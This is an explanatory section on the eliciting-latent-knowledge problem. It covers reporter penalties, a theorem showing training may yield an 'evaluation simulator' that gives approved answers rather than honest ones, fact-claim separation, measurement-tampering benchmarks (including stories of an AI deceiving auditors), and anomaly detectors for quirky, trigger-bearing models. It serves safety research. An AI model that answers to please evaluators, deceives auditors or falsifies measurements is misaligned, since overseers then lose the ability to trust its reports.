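
### Penalties on the reporter

Another approach is to choose between the two reporters by their structure, since they give the same answers in training. When the world model is small, the direct translator seems simpler. It needs a definition of each human concept in the world model's terms, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason about the world. But the size of that human model is fixed, whereas the definitions may become more complicated as the world model grows. If the world model represents individual atoms, the definition of "diamond"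 might be very long, and at some point the human simulator would be simpler.

Penalizing computation time has a similar weakness. The direct translator can reuse conclusions the world model has already computed, while the human simulator has to reason from the video for every question. But finding and combining the relevant conclusions could take longer than reasoning as a person would if the world model is large enough. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive because a training set with sufficiently hard inferences might give the direct translator a lasting advantage, although they do not know how to construct one.

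Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for using the later stages of the model's computation. The direct translator can answer once the model has computed where the diamond is, but the human simulator seems to need the finished video. The penalty can fail, however, if a robber undetectably disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is disabled, the model can compute that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but it can't yet compute whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers as soon as either fact is available would finish sooner than the direct translator, and its answer would be wrong if the robber then took the diamond.

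The human simulator works with any model that predicts video, while the direct translator works only with the model whose state it translates. A penalty for working with many models would therefore favour the direct translator. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which model it is attached to and giving nonsense answers for any other. This check adds little complexity if the model has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few laws would.

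Consistency across questions is harder to fake. Suppose two predicted scenes are almost identical, except that a torn edge reveals the fake image in one of them. A human simulator reports a theft only in that scene, and anyone who compares the two answers should find this suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give answers that pass every comparison people would make. How hard this is depends mainly on how people reason, so for a large enough world model it could again be easier than translation. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from conclusive.

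All these counterexamples come from ARC's worst-case method, which rejects a criterion if ARC can describe one plausible situation in which it selects the wrong reporter. They therefore show that none of these criteria is guaranteed to select the right reporter, but they don't show how often each would fail. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### When there is nothing to report

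Even a direct translator can report only what the world model has computed. Once a robber has put a permanent screen in front of the camera, later frames depend only on what the screen displays. A model can predict them perfectly without computing whether the robber then took the diamond, just as it can predict a free-swinging block's motion without estimating its mass. An efficient model would skip that calculation, so its latent state would contain no answer to translate.

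This would not count as a failure under ARC's definition, which requires the model to have the information and the reporter to answer wrongly anyway, but the owner would still lose the diamond. One possible remedy is to include recordings in which someone later removes the screen. The future frames would then depend on the diamond, so keeping track of it would improve the model's predictions. Another is to simulate the hidden scene using the general rules of motion that the model has learned from visible ones. This would require separating the diamond from everything else in the model's state, such as the walls and the lighting.

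### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues turned the problem of the two reporters into a theorem. They represent the environment as a graph of causes and effects that also includes the AI's answer and the reward for it. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the AI's own best guess. Formally, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′

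where P_A is the probability in the AI's own model of the environment. A football referee who follows a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide for an AI with enough information and a sufficiently accurate model. Rewarding correct answers would then encourage honesty if the evaluator could always identify them.

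Friedl and colleagues' main example is an AI that receives weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers ask it whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't include, so they have to judge its answers from the same measurements. Suppose they assume that every warm day is sunny, which is true of every report used in training. An honest AI earns full reward, but so does one that predicts the developers' judgement, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. Then reports arrive from a hotter country, where some warm days are overcast. On those days, the honest AI infers from the rainfall and wind that it was cloudy and answers "overcast", while the evaluation simulator answers "sunny".

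The theorem is that a training strategy may produce the evaluation simulator if three conditions hold. First, the evaluator rewards its own best guess and makes no mistakes during training. Second, the evaluator would make mistakes in some situations outside training. Third, the strategy is indifferent between all AIs that perform optimally in training, so it may produce any of them. The proof works because the goals of answering honestly and of giving answers the evaluator will approve lead to the same best behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

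If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, the result is stronger. Suppose the training reports include some warm, overcast days, and the developers mark "sunny" as correct for them. An honest AI then loses reward, so in almost all environments the theorem covers, every optimal AI is an evaluation simulator.

Friedl and colleagues say in their abstract that the result applies to any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. This is broader than the theorem, which also requires indifference. A training procedure that rewards only answers need not be indifferent, and might still tend to produce honest networks because it finds some functions more easily than others. The theorem does not give the probability of getting an evaluation simulator. It also assumes that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so it does not address the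 problem of translating between atoms and diamonds.

### Criteria outside the theorem

Two kinds of criteria can choose between models that fit the camera data equally well. One uses the network's internals, as ARC's penalties on the reporter do. The theorem doesn't cover these penalties, but they have their own counterexamples. The other relies on an assumption about which solution training will find. Some evidence suggests that training favours simple functions and that a strong model can correct some of the errors in a weaker model's labels. It is still unknown whether training favours the direct translator.

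Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to influence which solution a language model learns by describing the evaluator in each training prompt. In one experiment, the model had to judge whether a proposed answer to an addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for approving one, depending on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was. They then tested the model with a description unseen in training, of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. Its average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without the descriptions.

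The nine runs differed only in their random seed, but three of them still approved wrong answers. The method therefore made the better solution more likely but did not guarantee it. The experiment was also easier than the vault, because the researchers knew every sum and used the correct answers to calculate the rewards.

### A predictor that separates facts from claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a model that represents hidden facts as explicit statements. Before training, software would convert each source into a record of who claimed what. If a guard writes that the diamond is in the vault, the training data contain "the guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault". The statement "the diamond is in the vault" becomes a separate latent variable, whose probability the model must estimate. Only measurements,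 proofs and similar evidence enter the data as facts.

Someone could then ask the model whether the diamond is there as a separate question from what the guard would say. During training, the model has to consider a claim's truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes further statements that might explain the evidence, and the model assigns each a probability. The final prediction depends on these probabilities, so an explanation that doesn't support the model's conclusion should increase the training loss.

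The model is disinterested in the sense that training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even when a separate check screens its outputs. They group possible models by their training loss and derive the bound

P(dangerous model) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small, because a dangerous model would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way, but it does not measure them.

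The human simulator is a reason to doubt that C is small. One simple rule, "answer as people would", could produce coordinated errors about every well-hidden theft. If training favoured this rule even for factual questions, such errors would not be rare. Separating facts from claims should prevent this, but only if the variable named "the diamond is in the vault" comes to represent whether the diamond is actually there. A variable that represented whether the diamond appears to be there would explain the guard's statements at least as well, including the mistaken ones.

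Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will prevail because one fact can explain many claims in different contexts. They present this form of the simplicity argument as a premise for researchers to test. They acknowledge that their design does not fully solve ELK, since the network could contain information that never appears in its verbal statements. The paper gives requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but no completed algorithm, so the proposal is not yet a tested alternative to existing world models.

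### Detecting falsified measurements

Researchers can test methods for the vault problem by creating cases where they know the truth and withholding it from the method. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four such datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. One consists of short computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" change the contents of a vault. Three measurements then check the greatest shine and greatest hardness in the vault, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one falsified case, all three measurements still indicate a diamond after the robber removes it, because the robber leaves an equally hard rock and other code overwrites the shine reading and the printed description.

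Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they are sometimes wrong. The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to separate real successes from falsified ones. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen real success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen falsified one, so guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they trained a model on the true labels.

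The simplest method was to train on the trusted cases and hope the model would generalise correctly, as in ARC's original proposal. Another method trained a probe on cases where the measurements disagreed, which can be a sign of failed tampering, and applied it to cases where they all agreed. This probe did best on a dataset of stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors instead of earning the money, but it was still far from perfect. The simple methods either failed on these stories or tended to rate falsified successes above real ones.

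On a dataset of computer functions that could pass their tests while being wrong, no method came close to the model trained on true labels, and the simple methods did better than the probes. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple ones. According to the paper's text, none of the four came close to the model trained on true labels, but according to its summary table, all four did. The researchers used the true labels to decide which methods to present in the main text, which the owner of a real vault could not do.

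A different approach is to try to detect when a model reaches its usual prediction in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes using cases without tampering to find why predicted images normally show the diamond in place, then checking whether the same reason applies to a new case. This does not require anyone to label a successful theft.

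Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors based on this idea. Quirky models are language models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when a particular name appears in the prompt. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers suggest that such detectors may be good enough for low-stakes uses but need improvement before high-stakes use. EleutherAI, the group behind this work, also found that detection became significantly worse when the names in the prompts varied at random, so a detector that depends on such details could fail when the setting changes.

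All these methods need a set of trusted cases, and a vault owner could not be certain that every one was free of tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that its detector's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the hidden trigger it was meant to detect. A few undetected thefts among the trusted recordings might therefore be tolerable, if the result holds for tampering that a planner finds for itself as well as for triggers planted by researchers.
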